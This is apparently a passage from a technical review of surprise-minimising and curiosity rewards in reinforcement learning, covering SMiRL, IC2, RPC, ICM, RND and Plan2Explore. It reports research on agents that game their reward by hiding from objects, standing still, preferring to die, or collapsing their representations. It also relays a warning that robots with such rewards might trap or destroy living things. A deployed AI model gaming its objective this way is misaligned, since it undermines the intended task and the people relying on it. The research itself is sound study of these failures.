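In a stable environment, little happens unless the agent makes it happen, so the dark-room problem returns in full. Berseth and colleagues measure stability with an entropy gap, a difference between state entropies that is negative for unstable environments. Their small Tetris has a gap of −10.4. Among the Atari games, a standard reinforcement learning benchmark, Assault has a gap of −45.6, but Gravitar has 4.3 and Berzerk 14.3. They expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games because those games are stable.

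Hugessen's group built two simple games to show the contrast. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that move randomly around a grid. In Maze, only the agent moves, and it has to find an exit. The density again has a separate yes-or-no variable for each cell. Suppose a single butterfly wanders over a 10-by-10 grid and spends 1% of its time in each cell. At every step, the occupied cell contributes 4.61 nats of surprise and the 99 empty cells together contribute another 0.99, so the butterfly adds 5.60 nats per step while it is free. Once the agent has caught it, this surprise shrinks towards zero as empty frames build up in the record.

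Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-minimising agent learned to catch butterflies on a large 32-by-32 grid, where an agent acting at random caught few. Its result on the small grid is weaker evidence of learning, because even the random agent caught most of the butterflies there. In the maze, the surprise-minimising agent stood still. An agent with the opposite reward, −ln p(s), found the exit but avoided the butterflies.

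Furutanpey and Dustdar have since independently tested SMiRL on the same two games. They used small grids, 15 seeds and SMiRL's published default settings, and compared it with RND and with a DQN agent trained on the task reward.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 0.01 |
| RND (novelty-seeking) | 3.26 | 1.00 |
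| DQN with task reward | 4.11 | 0.93 |

The failure in the maze was expected. The butterfly result is more damaging, because SMiRL is meant for this kind of environment and a novelty-seeking method caught more. SMiRL caught only slightly more than the 2.45 butterflies that Furutanpey and Dustdar calculate for an agent that cannot see where the butterflies are. Training time may explain part of this, since their agents had 250,000 steps on Butterflies and those of Hugessen's group had 10 million. The default settings may also not suit a new game. Still, this is the only independent test of the pair, and it does not support the idea that a disorderly environment is enough to make surprise minimisation the better choice.

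Low entropy also has to coincide with doing well at the task, which an entropy measurement alone can't guarantee. Hugessen's group tried the reward on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games not chosen for their entropy. In Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the game score ended up with about the same state entropy as a random one. Skilled play in these games therefore has little effect on entropy, so an agent rewarded for low entropy learns little about playing well. In the full Atari version of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the surprise-minimising agent scored zero. The traffic flows whether or not the player crosses, so crossing doesn't make it more predictable.

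SMiRL did best on tasks that Berseth's group had chosen because they were unstable and their dangers looked unusual. These results show that useful behaviour can emerge from this reward without a designer specifying the task, but not how often environments chosen for other reasons would have both properties.

### Combining familiarity with other signals

A designer who has a task reward can add SMiRL's reward to it with a small weight. Berseth and colleagues report that this speeds up learning. An agent rewarded for staying in familiar conditions has a reason to avoid accidents before it has learned the task.

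Two early follow-ups used this sum. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied it to an agent that influences energy use through prices. A weight of about 0.12 worked best, and energy use was steadier than with the task reward alone. Chen (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization*, trained agents on computer-generated game levels and found that the extra reward improved their play on levels they had not seen. Chen fitted the density to states from the training history instead of restarting it each episode, which gives the agent a longer memory.

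The same reward can produce imitation if the designer fills the agent's record with states from a demonstration before the episode begins. Doing what the demonstrator did then leads to familiar states. If the record in the two-state example starts with 20 demonstrated visits to B, the agent's first reward is −0.05 for going to B and −3.09 for going to A. The designer has supplied the agent's expectations, much as the experimenters did for the mountain car, and they are just as open to revision. After 20 visits of its own to A, the agent would find both states equally familiar.

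SMiRL also needed help with exploration. An agent can't learn to prefer a calm place that it has never found, and a reward for familiarity gives it no reason to look for one. On the treadmill and in HauntedHouse, Berseth and colleagues got better results by adding a novelty bonus called ICM, the kind of reward SMiRL was meant to replace. The two rewards are compatible because they measure different things. As Berseth explains, ICM rewards the agent when a learned forward model fails to predict what happens next, whereas SMiRL penalises states that the agent has rarely encountered. A humanoid can therefore be rewarded both for trying a movement whose effects it can't yet predict and for staying on the treadmill.

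A comparison with live animals was less encouraging. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, had mice cross an arena to reach water while a robot chased them and blew air at them. They trained TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model, on a simulation of the same task. The agent succeeded in about 80% of runs and the mice in 86%. The mice paused near the entrance in about 28% of runs, but the agent never did so in 1,000 runs. Han and colleagues added a penalty for surprise, based on SMiRL, to make the agent more cautious, but it still did not wait at the entrance. They attribute this to the penalty treating all surprises alike, so that it also discourages a sudden move from danger to safety.

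This is weak evidence against SMiRL itself, because Han and colleagues replaced the density over states with the world model's prediction error to save computation. A dash across the arena is not penalised if the model predicts it well. Under SMiRL's density, waiting in one place would be the most familiar thing the agent could do. Their printed formula also has the opposite sign to the penalty they describe, so taken literally it would reward the agent for surprises.

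### What a density over states leaves out

SMiRL learns no world model, and the agent can't use its density over states to predict what will happen if it moves left. The agent's foresight in HauntedHouse comes from its policy, which learned over many episodes to favour actions that lead to higher total reward. If someone moved the walls, the agent couldn't plan a new route and would have to learn again by trial and error.

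The agent's experience would also make poor training data for a world model. A forward model trained on data from the maze would learn what happens when the agent stands still but nothing about the exit.

SMiRL's behaviour also depends heavily on how the designer describes the state, a limitation that Berseth and colleagues acknowledge. The cell-by-cell density for Tetris records how often each square is full but not which squares are full together. A board of 40 cells that alternates between completely full and completely empty is highly regular, with a state entropy of 0.69 nats. But the density models the cells as 40 independent coin tosses and assigns 27.7 nats of surprise to every frame. For images, Berseth's group also tried fitting the density to a compressed code from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to summarise an image in a few numbers and rebuild it from them.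 Which images count as familiar then depends on the details the network keeps.

The density doesn't capture the order of events either. The agent walking round a ring of ten rooms receives a surprise penalty of 2.30 nats in every room, although each room determines which one comes next. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) instead penalises the entropy rate, which is the average uncertainty about the next state once the current one is known. The walker's entropy rate is zero, so it could keep walking without penalty. However, an agent has to learn how its world moves from one state to the next to estimate the entropy rate.

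## Rewarding predictability inside a learned model of the world

If an agent sees only part of its world, it can lower the surprise of its observations by looking away from whatever is hard to predict. SMiRL has this weakness when it models the density of observations rather than full states. Two other methods take the reward from a learned dynamics model instead. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for keeping its beliefs about the world stable, including beliefs about things out of view. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) starts with an ordinary task reward and adds a term that favours states the model predicted.

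Both methods learn a latent model. An encoder turns each observation into a short code z, called a latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The encoder is learned too, so a state can become more predictable simply because its code omits information about the observation.

### Keeping track of things out of view

Rhinehart and colleagues describe an agent in a field with a wandering goat. An agent rewarded for predictable observations can face away from the goat. One rewarded for being certain about the state of the field has to find the goat and watch it. One rewarded for beliefs that are certain and also stay the same has a reason to build a fence. Rhinehart and colleagues want the third incentive, and they call their method intrinsic control via information capture, or IC2.

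At each step the latent model produces a belief q_t about the latent state from the images and actions so far. The agent also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs during the episode. With E as the average over states drawn from q_t, the paper compares four rewards:

- Certainty, E[ln q_t(z)], is highest when the agent knows the current state.
- Niche creation, E[ln q̄(z)], is the SMiRL reward applied to beliefs.
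- IC2, E[ln q̄(z) − ln q_t(z)], equals −KL[q_t || q̄] and is highest when the current belief matches the average.
- Information gain is how far the latest image moves the belief from the model's forecast.

They also test the sum of niche creation and information gain. In an invented example, at each step, a particle jumps to one of four cells at random until the agent freezes it. Once the averages have settled, the rewards per step are as follows.

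| Behaviour | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 | Niche creation + information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the particle | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| Watches it jump | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Freezes it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only niche creation makes freezing the single best behaviour. IC2 gives the same perfect score to an agent that stays permanently ignorant, because a belief that is always equally vague never departs from its average. The paper's stated aim is to minimise the entropy of the latent states the agent visits, but its main reward penalises changes of belief rather than uncertainty. Rhinehart and colleagues added the term −ln q_t to encourage exploration.

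The agent has to find a particle before controlling it, partly because it can freeze only nearby particles. The model also has to represent the particle. If the model has never learned that particles exist, its belief about an empty room is already certain and stable, and the agent can earn full reward by standing still.

Rhinehart and colleagues therefore train a second policy just for exploration. It earns a curiosity reward where seven copies of the dynamics model disagree. In every round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy each collect 20 episodes, and the world model learns from all 40. The stability reward does not have to produce good training data by itself, because half of the data comes from a policy with nearly the opposite goal.

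### IC2 against random actions

The tests used three kinds of environment. In TwoRoom, particles move in one room while the other is empty, and the agent can freeze any particle in view. The small version has two particles on a 5-by-5 grid and a 3-by-3 view. The large version has five particles on a 15-by-15 grid and a 5-by-5 view. In a 3D room, the agent can freeze a bouncing box or trap it against a wall. In a VizDoom arena, the agent turns on the spot and can shoot approaching monsters. None of the learned rewards included the game score. Rhinehart and colleagues trained each agent three times for 5 million steps and averaged over 150 test episodes.

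| Agent | Particles frozen, small | Particles frozen, large | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 58% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation + information gain | 92% | 67% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 0% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 0% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 26% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 11% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Random actions | 61% | 27% | 54% | 14.2 |
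| Oracle with privileged information | 98% | 89% | 95% | 28.0 |

IC2 came close to the oracle in the small room and did as well as the oracle in the test with monsters. SMiRL did worse than random actions in all four tests, and Rhinehart and colleagues saw it hide from the moving objects.

Niche creation also did worse than random actions in every environment, although it is the most direct way to reward low surprise inside the model. The example suggests that this is because never looking and watching both earn −1.39, so an agent that starts out not knowing where the particle is gains nothing from finding it until it also freezes the particle. In the 3D room, the niche creation and IC2 rewards both fell while an agent approached the box and rose only after the agent had trapped it.

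The sum with information gain has a different weakness. In the example, it gives watching and freezing the same score. In the arena, the agent kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view and killed none. In the 3D room, it tended to pin the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the remaining movement gave the agent more information gain.

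These results support IC2 as a way to control moving objects, but all the environments contained objects that the agent could stop, and each method had only three training runs. The paper also warns that several robots with this reward might learn to trap or disable one another, and that a robot near living things might trap or destroy them to remove its uncertainty about them.

### A price on sensor information

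Robust predictable control (RPC) derives a reward for predictability from data compression. A car's lane-keeping system may receive millions of bits from its camera, but it needs only a few to locate the car in its lane. Eysenbach and colleagues train an agent to maximise task reward while its codes carry no more than a fixed amount of information about its observations.

The quantity to limit is the mutual information I(s; z), the average amount that the code z reveals about the observation s. Let φ(z|s) be the encoder's distribution over codes. For any other distribution m(z),

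I(s; z) ≤ E[ln φ(z|s) − ln m(z)].

The gap between the two sides is the divergence between the true distribution of codes and m, so a better guess at the codes gives a tighter bound. Earlier methods used a fixed bell curve for m, which charges the agent for the whole code at every step, even if it could have worked out the code in advance. RPC replaces the bell curve with the dynamics model's forecast, m(z'|z, a), where a is the action and z' the next code. The agent then pays only for information that the forecast did not contain. With a price λ per unit of information, the reward becomes

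r + λ [ln m(z'|z, a) − ln φ(z'|s')],

where r is the task reward and s' the next observation. Averaged over the encoder's draws, the bracket is −KL[φ(z'|s') || m(z'|z, a)]. On average, the "bonus" is therefore zero at best.

The penalty weight starts at one millionth. The algorithm raises it when the agent is over its budget and lowers it when the agent is under.

Suppose the code is a single number, and the encoder turns the next observation into a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The table shows the bonus at z' = 1 for two forecasts with the same standard deviation.

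| Mean of the forecast | ln m | ln φ | Bonus before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (well predicted) | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| 3.0 (badly predicted) | −8.23 | −0.23 | −8.00 |

Here the bonus is the same when averaged over all the codes the encoder might draw. The agent is penalised for 0.03 bits when the forecast is good and 11.5 bits when it is bad. Suppose the badly predicted step has a task reward of 1.5 and the well predicted step has a task reward of 1. If λ is 0.1 per nat, the badly predicted step totals 0.70 and the well predicted step 1.00, so the agent takes the well predicted step. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 1.42 and 1.00, and the agent takes the badly predicted step.

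With the fixed bell curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average penalty would be 0.82 nats for either step. A confident forecast therefore lowers the penalty a lot when it is right and raises it a lot when it is wrong. The model can limit the increase by being less confident. If it widens the wrong forecast to a standard deviation of 2, the average penalty falls from 8 nats to 1.42.

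### What the compressed agents could do

Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with three other compression methods on four simulated control tasks, and with two of those methods on two image-based tasks. RPC earned more reward for the same amount of information on almost all the tasks. On a walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC scored 3,562. A method with a recurrent network, which can also carry information forward in time, scored 1,978, and the two methods that used a fixed bell curve scored about 530.

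The penalty on bits changed how the agents behaved. In a driving simulator, agents on a small budget overtook fewer cars and kept a longer distance from the car in front. They used more bits when another car was within 15 metres, so staying further back reduced the number they needed. On a walking task, contact with the ground took more bits, and the compressed agent took longer steps. On a running task, agents with smaller budgets used less of the code. An agent with a budget of 10 bits used 10 of the code's 50 numbers, and one with 0.3 bits used two.

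An agent that relies on forecasts should cope better when its sensors fail. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by deleting observations at random, up to open-loop control, in which the agent acts without new observations. RPC filled each gap with the model's forecast. Its advantage over an ordinary agent with a separately trained dynamics model grew as they deleted more observations.

They also proved that acting open-loop lowers the expected return by at most R√(C/2), where R is the highest possible return and C is the information budget per episode. This guarantee is weak in practice. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the bound is useful only if the agent uses less than 0.02 nats per step, and the agents in these tests had budgets of 0.1 and 3 bits. The evidence for open-loop control therefore comes from the experiments.

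Compression also helped a simulated four-legged robot cope with heavier limbs, less friction and observations altered to mislead it. The altered observations flipped the robot over when the agent was allowed 3 or more bits per observation, but it stayed upright when the agent was allowed fewer. Eysenbach and colleagues note that agents with few bits often get less reward on the task they trained for, and they do not present compression as the best way to make agents robust.

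After an agent had trained on pushing an object, a simple search over one or two of its learned codes solved new tasks, such as opening a drawer, with less experience than an agent learning from scratch needed. On the hardest of these tasks, the agent learning from scratch eventually did better than the search.

### When everything looks predictable

An RPC agent can lower its information penalty by improving its model, by going to more predictable states, or by making its encoder drop detail. In the extreme case, called representation collapse, the encoder gives every observation the same code. The model then forecasts that code perfectly and the penalty is zero at every step, but the agent can no longer tell a wall from a door.

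Collapse can also be partial. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) analyses a case where two actions lead to visibly different outcomes but the encoder gives both outcomes the same code, so a forward model still achieves zero prediction error. To prevent this, the paper trains the encoder so that the agent's action can be predicted from the codes. If the actions are −1 and +1, equally likely, and their outcomes share a code, the best guess of the action is 0 and the mean squared error is 1, so training now penalises the shared code.

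RPC relies on the task reward to prevent collapse. Its encoder learns partly from estimates of future reward, so if the task requires going through the door, the agent loses reward when its code omits the door. The budget also helps, because λ falls once the agent is within it, which reduces the pressure to discard more information. Without a task reward, a constant code would be an optimal solution. Even with one, RPC discards whatever the task doesn't need, which is intended but makes its model poorly suited to be a general world model.

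IC2 has no task reward, so it needs another way to keep its latent code from losing information. Its latent model learns to reconstruct the camera images, and giving two different images the same code makes the reconstruction worse. The control policy's training signal does not reach the encoder or the dynamics model. Rhinehart and colleagues give simplicity as the reason, but this also stops the agent from raising its reward by simplifying the code. The exploration policy keeps supplying images of things that the control policy might avoid.

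A model trained to reconstruct images can still ignore small objects. The IC2 decoder treats each colour value, between 0 and 1, as Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. If the model leaves a one-pixel object out of a 64-by-64 image, its three wrong colour values add at most 1.5 nats to the training loss. If the object jumps at random, encoding its new position takes ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats, at every step. The model therefore achieves a lower loss by ignoring the object, and the agent then has no reason to look for it. The model is less likely to ignore larger objects because leaving them out makes more pixels wrong.

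### From a goal to a safeguard

Later work mostly uses predictability to support a task reward. In *Simplifying Model-based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) developed RPC's idea into a method called aligned latent models. They were concerned that an agent trained on imagined experience tends to seek out states where its model is wrong, because some of those errors look like high rewards. They trained the encoder, model and policy on one objective, which adds up predicted rewards, subtracts the disagreement between the model and the encoder, and is a lower bound on the expected return. They used a separate target encoder to measure the disagreement when training the encoder and model, and found that this made learning stable. The method needed as little experience as the best earlier methods, or less, and came close to the best possible returns in about half the time that SAC,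 a standard model-free algorithm, needed.

Rewarding predictability can also make robots easier for people to anticipate. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (revised 2025) trains agents to maximise the task reward minus a weighted penalty for uncertainty about the next state. In simulated robotics and driving tasks, the agents became much more predictable and still earned close to the best reward.

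Few recent papers advocate rewarding predictability as a way to explore or collect training data. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys extra reward signals, and those it describes from world models reward disagreement between models, expected novelty and an expanding range of reachable states. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which is about training world models, rewards an agent for improvement in the model's predictions over all the transitions the agent has visited. In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues noted that the most informative states may be the hardest to compress, and suggested maximising information during exploration and minimising it when training the policy. IC2 similarly divides the work between its two policies.

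*Biased Dreams* (2026) found that when a recurrent latent model continues a sequence without new observations, its forecasts drift towards regions with plenty of training data and overestimate the reward. The same models predicted reward accurately when given an observation at every step. A predictability bonus computed on imagined sequences could therefore be high because the forecast has drifted towards well-sampled regions, even though the real action would lead elsewhere. RPC is less prone to this error because it compares each forecast with a real next observation.

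A high task score doesn't rule the problem out. According to *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), agents can earn high rewards even when their models' forecasts become inaccurate after only a few steps, possibly because the policy and value networks compensate. RPC's test with missing observations is more informative about the model than its task scores, because the agent must act on the forecasts alone.

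## Curiosity agents: which experience trains a better world model

A world model improves by training on events it cannot yet predict. An agent rewarded for low surprise avoids those events, so it seems likely to collect the wrong data. An agent with a curiosity reward seeks them out, but it may also keep seeking events that stay unpredictable however often it sees them.

An invented example shows both problems. An agent can press three levers, each of which makes a number appear. The known lever always gives 0, and the agent's forward model predicts 0. The random lever gives −1 or +1 with equal probability, and after many presses the model predicts the average, 0. The learnable lever always gives 2, but the agent has rarely pressed it, and the model predicts 1.

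The squared errors are 0 for the known lever and 1 for each of the others. An agent rewarded for low error keeps pressing the known lever and never learns what the learnable one does. An agent rewarded for high error has no reason to prefer the learnable lever to the random one. If it learns what the learnable lever does, only the random lever still gives a reward.

### Four curiosity rewards

The most direct curiosity reward is the error of a forward model. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, measured this error in learned features φ instead of pixels. They called the method the intrinsic curiosity module, or ICM. Its reward is

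r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²,

where s′ is the next state, φ̂(s′) is the model's forecast of its features and η is a scaling factor. With pixels, an agent watching leaves in a breeze would stay curious about them indefinitely, since no model can forecast every leaf. ICM therefore trains the features on a different task, which is to work out from two successive states what action the agent took. The leaves don't help with that, so the network has no incentive to represent them.

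*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. With ICM's features, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The experimenters hid the end of each episode, so dying only sent the agent back to the start. The agents mostly avoided dying because they could already predict the start, which therefore gave them little reward. SMiRL's agents had an incentive to die until their designers fixed the episode length. The Atari scores show that curiosity often leads agents to do what game designers reward, but they don't measure the quality of the forward models.

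Random network distillation, or RND, asks the agent to predict something other than the future. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, set up a target network f with random weights that never change, and trained a second network f̂ to copy its output on the observations the agent collects. The reward for an observation x is

r = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The copy is poor for unfamiliar observations and improves with repetition, so RND rewards novelty. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the best agent combined RND with the game score and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the reward is hard to interpret and that nobody can predict how fast it will fall with repeated visits. RND also learns nothing about the effects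 of actions, so an agent that needs a world model must train one separately.

Another approach is to train several forward models and reward the agent where they disagree. In Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, the reward is the variance of the forecasts:

r = average over the models of ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f_k(s, a) is the forecast of model k for action a in state s, and f̄ is the average forecast. The models start from different random weights and train on different samples of the agent's data, so they differ most where data are scarce. Unlike prediction error, this reward does not depend on what happens next. The agent can compute it before acting.

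Learning progress, the last of the four, is the idea that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. Achiam and Sastry (2017), in *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured it as the fall in the surprise of a transition over k updates of the model:

r = ln p_t(s′|s, a) − ln p_{t−k}(s′|s, a),

where p_t is the current model and p_{t−k} the earlier one. *Curiosity-Critic* instead subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain after training, which it calls the noise floor. It derives this from the total improvement over everything the agent has visited. If the agent does not discount the future, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving the error now minus the error of the finished model. A second network, the critic, learns to predict that final error.

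Suppose that the three models in an ensemble predict 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the learnable lever and agree on the other two levers, and that the critic has learned the correct noise floor.

| Reward | Known lever | Random lever | Learnable lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low error | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| High error | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RND | about 0 | about 0 | above 0 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Error minus noise floor | 0 | 0 | 1 |

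The last three rewards all favour the learnable lever. RND does so because the agent has seen −1 and +1 many times but 2 only rarely.

### The noisy television

The standard illustration of the random lever is a television showing static. An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch it indefinitely, because each frame is as unpredictable as the last. Burda and colleagues tested this in their large-scale study, using a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent received prediction-error rewards and a task reward for reaching the far room. They then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning was drastically slower with the television, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

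ICM's features can filter out a television that the agent cannot affect. They fail when the agent holds the remote control, because the picture then contains evidence of the agent's action, as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes. RND avoids one cause of the problem, since its target always gives the same output for the same picture. But if the television keeps showing new pictures, each one is still novel to RND. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) notes that when noise depends on the agent's actions and is diffuse enough, RND's predictor network may never learn its target well, and the agent can still get stuck.

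The disagreement reward fades on the random lever because the models' predictions converge as each averages over more presses. Suppose each model in a large ensemble predicts the average of n presses from its own data. Its expected squared error on the next press is 1 + 1/n, and the expected variance between models is 1/n. After 4 presses these are 1.25 and 0.25. After 100 presses they are 1.01 and 0.01, so the error stays near 1 while the reward almost disappears. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. If every model predicted 1 on the learnable lever, the variance would be 0 and the error would still be 1.

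In 2019, Pathak and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to another 0, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, the disagreement reward was almost zero for both, but the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the 1s. Disagreement also did better than prediction error in the maze with the television, and about equally well when the television was absent. On a real robot arm, the disagreement agent touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for prediction error. The robot result is harder to interpret, because the disagreement agent also used a more efficient training method.

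Learning progress works only if the agent measures it well. Suppose one update moves a prediction halfway towards the number just seen. On the learnable lever, the error falls from 1 to 0.25, which is progress of 0.75. On the random lever, a result of +1 moves the prediction from 0 to 0.5, and the error on that result also falls from 1 to 0.25. The measured progress is the same, but the model has become worse, because its expected error on the next press has risen from 1 to 1.25. This false signal fades only as the updates become smaller. *Curiosity-Critic* uses a learned noise floor partly to address this problem, since the critic can pool many noisy measurements. In a grid world with both learnable and random transitions, it trained a more accurate world model than prediction error, RND or visit counts did. The experiment did not include ensembles.

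Despite its theoretical advantage, learning progress is not always the better reward in practice. Achiam and Sastry found raw surprise more reliable on their simulated control tasks, which had no randomness to trap an agent seeking surprise. On one easy task, the model converged so early that the progress reward was exactly zero. But Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, found that a learning-progress reward led to better world models than RND or disagreement in a 3D world containing other agents, some of them unpredictable.

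### Plan2Explore: imagining where the model is uncertain

Plan2Explore, from Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, uses disagreement to collect data for a world model. It builds on Dreamer, an early version of DreamerV3. Exploration repeats four steps:

1. Train the world model on all the data collected so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the encoded next image from the model's current state and an action.
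3. Train the policy inside the world model, with the variance of the five forecasts as its reward.
4. Run the policy in the real environment and add the results to the data.

Training in imagination matters because a place becomes less surprising once the model trains on data from it. A model-free agent can measure the surprise only after going there, when that data is already available. Plan2Explore can instead head for places several steps away that it predicts will be informative.

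Sekar and colleagues derive the reward from information gain, which is expected surprise minus irreducible surprise. Each of the five networks predicts a Gaussian with the same fixed variance, so the irreducible part is constant. The agent therefore only has to maximise expected surprise, and it uses the variance across the networks' forecasts as a substitute. As a result, the reward covers only what the agent can learn about averages. If a lever's results might be either ±1 or ±3, finding out which would earn no reward, because the average is 0 in both cases.

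The tests used 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, and three random seeds. In the zero-shot test, the agent explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward, then received the reward function and trained a new policy entirely inside its world model. In the few-shot test, which used eight tasks, the agent explored for 1 million steps and then collected 150,000 steps with the task reward. The table gives average scores.

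| How the agent collected its data | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 563.6 | 643.7 |
| Prediction error | 489.3 | 538.0 |
| Random actions | 342.1 | 155.2 |
| Dreamer, with task reward throughout | 694.8 | 700.3 |

Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average without knowing the task beforehand, and 92% after a little practice on it (the few-shot test). A version that could plan only one step ahead averaged just 258.8 in that test, so planning further ahead provided much of the benefit.

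Plan2Explore's advantage over prediction error looks less secure when the tasks are compared one by one than when their scores are averaged. It scored higher on 12 of the 20 zero-shot tasks and lower on 8. Half of its total lead comes from one task, swinging up a pendulum, where it scored 792.7 against 56.8 for prediction error. Random actions scored higher than Plan2Explore on four tasks.

In another test, Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its world model for running backwards and for flipping in both directions. Dreamer did about as badly on these new tasks as an agent whose model had learned from random actions, while Plan2Explore's model worked for all of them. Dreamer's model was narrow because Dreamer had collected good data about running forwards but little about other movements.

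### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

By 2026 researchers were asking which kind of curiosity helps a world model most, rather than whether curiosity helps at all. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the disagreement method to autonomous driving, with ICM and RND as baselines in the same model. The broadest comparison is the 2026 study by Keller and colleagues, who judged each of their 24 rewards by how useful the resulting world model was for later tasks.

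The rewards can be grouped into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on a model's error, uncertainty or progress. Entropy rewards favour states the agent has rarely visited. Competency rewards favour actions or skills that an observer could reliably identify from their outcomes.

The agents explored 25 simulated control tasks for 1 million steps each, and Craftax Classic, a survival game with gathering and crafting, for 5 million. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family in both. On the control tasks, where agents sensed their joints directly, many rewards produced models as useful as those of an agent trained on the task. Craftax was harder. Agents played it from images, and the best result was 51% of the score achieved with task training. Many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random exploration in Craftax.

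Plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, with no clear disadvantage against more elaborate methods. Keller and colleagues suggest that a simpler reward can work in a rich environment with good features. Noise is therefore a reason to be careful when using prediction error to collect data, but not a reason to avoid it.

Never Give Up was the best reward across the vision tasks that require combining skills. It multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. The episodic term is close to SMiRL's reward with the sign reversed.

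Models that reconstruct images generally did better than models that only predict codes, except with competency rewards in Craftax. More training in imagination improved an agent's first attempts at Craftax but then made it slower to adapt to new experience. A ranking of rewards may therefore change with the model and the amount of practice allowed.

### Choosing between seeking and avoiding surprise

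Rather than fix the sign of the reward, Hugessen and colleagues let the agent find out which sign suits its environment. At the start of each episode, their surprise-adaptive agent chooses between SMiRL's reward, ln p(s), and its negative. The choice is made by a multi-armed bandit, a simple algorithm for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. After episode m, the bandit receives the feedback

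f_m = |(H_m − H_rand) / H_rand|,

where H_m is the entropy of the density fitted to that episode's states and H_rand is the average for an agent acting at random. The idea is that an agent whose entropy differs greatly from the random agent's must be controlling something. If H_rand is 10 nats, and the agent reaches 13 by seeking surprise and 6 by avoiding it, the feedback is 0.3 for seeking and 0.4 for avoiding. The bandit comes to favour avoiding, but occasionally tries seeking again.

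Two earlier methods alternated between the two aims at fixed intervals. The bandit instead adapts its choice of aim, and the policy receives that choice as an input, so one network can learn both behaviours. Hugessen and colleagues tested the bandit on the same games as the two fixed rewards.

| Environment | Aim the agent settled on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Seek surprise | Found the goal consistently |
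| Tetris | Avoid surprise | Survived all 200 steps |
| Butterflies, 32-by-32 grid | Avoid surprise | Caught more than half |
| Butterflies, 10-by-10 grid | Seek surprise | Learned to avoid butterflies |

The bandit chose well in three of these four cases. The exception was the small butterfly grid, where random movement already catches most of the butterflies. Avoiding them changes the entropy at least as much as catching the rest, so the feedback rewarded avoidance, which was wrong for the task. In the simplified version of Freeway, the adaptive agent scored about as well as one trained on the game score. In the full Atari version, it did slightly better than an agent that always sought surprise.

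The feedback measures how much the agent influences entropy, which can differ from how much it learns. A television with a remote control could also attract this agent if using the remote raised the agent's entropy far enough above the random agent's. The agent also has no world model, so these results can't show which aim would produce better training data for one.

### The comparison nobody has made

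No published experiment appears to have trained the same world model on data from a surprise-minimising policy and on data from a surprise-seeking one, then compared the two models. Keller and colleagues' three families do not include rewards for low surprise. Hugessen and colleagues compare both kinds of agent, but on game scores and entropy.

The indirect evidence favours seeking surprise. The cheetah experiment shows that a model trained on a narrow range of behaviour can fail outside it, and an agent that stands still in a maze has a narrower range than one that runs. Data from random actions can be just as inadequate. In Plan2Explore's zero-shot test, random-action data led to a score of 0.8 on running, compared with 784.5 for Plan2Explore's data, probably because random actions never make a cheetah run.

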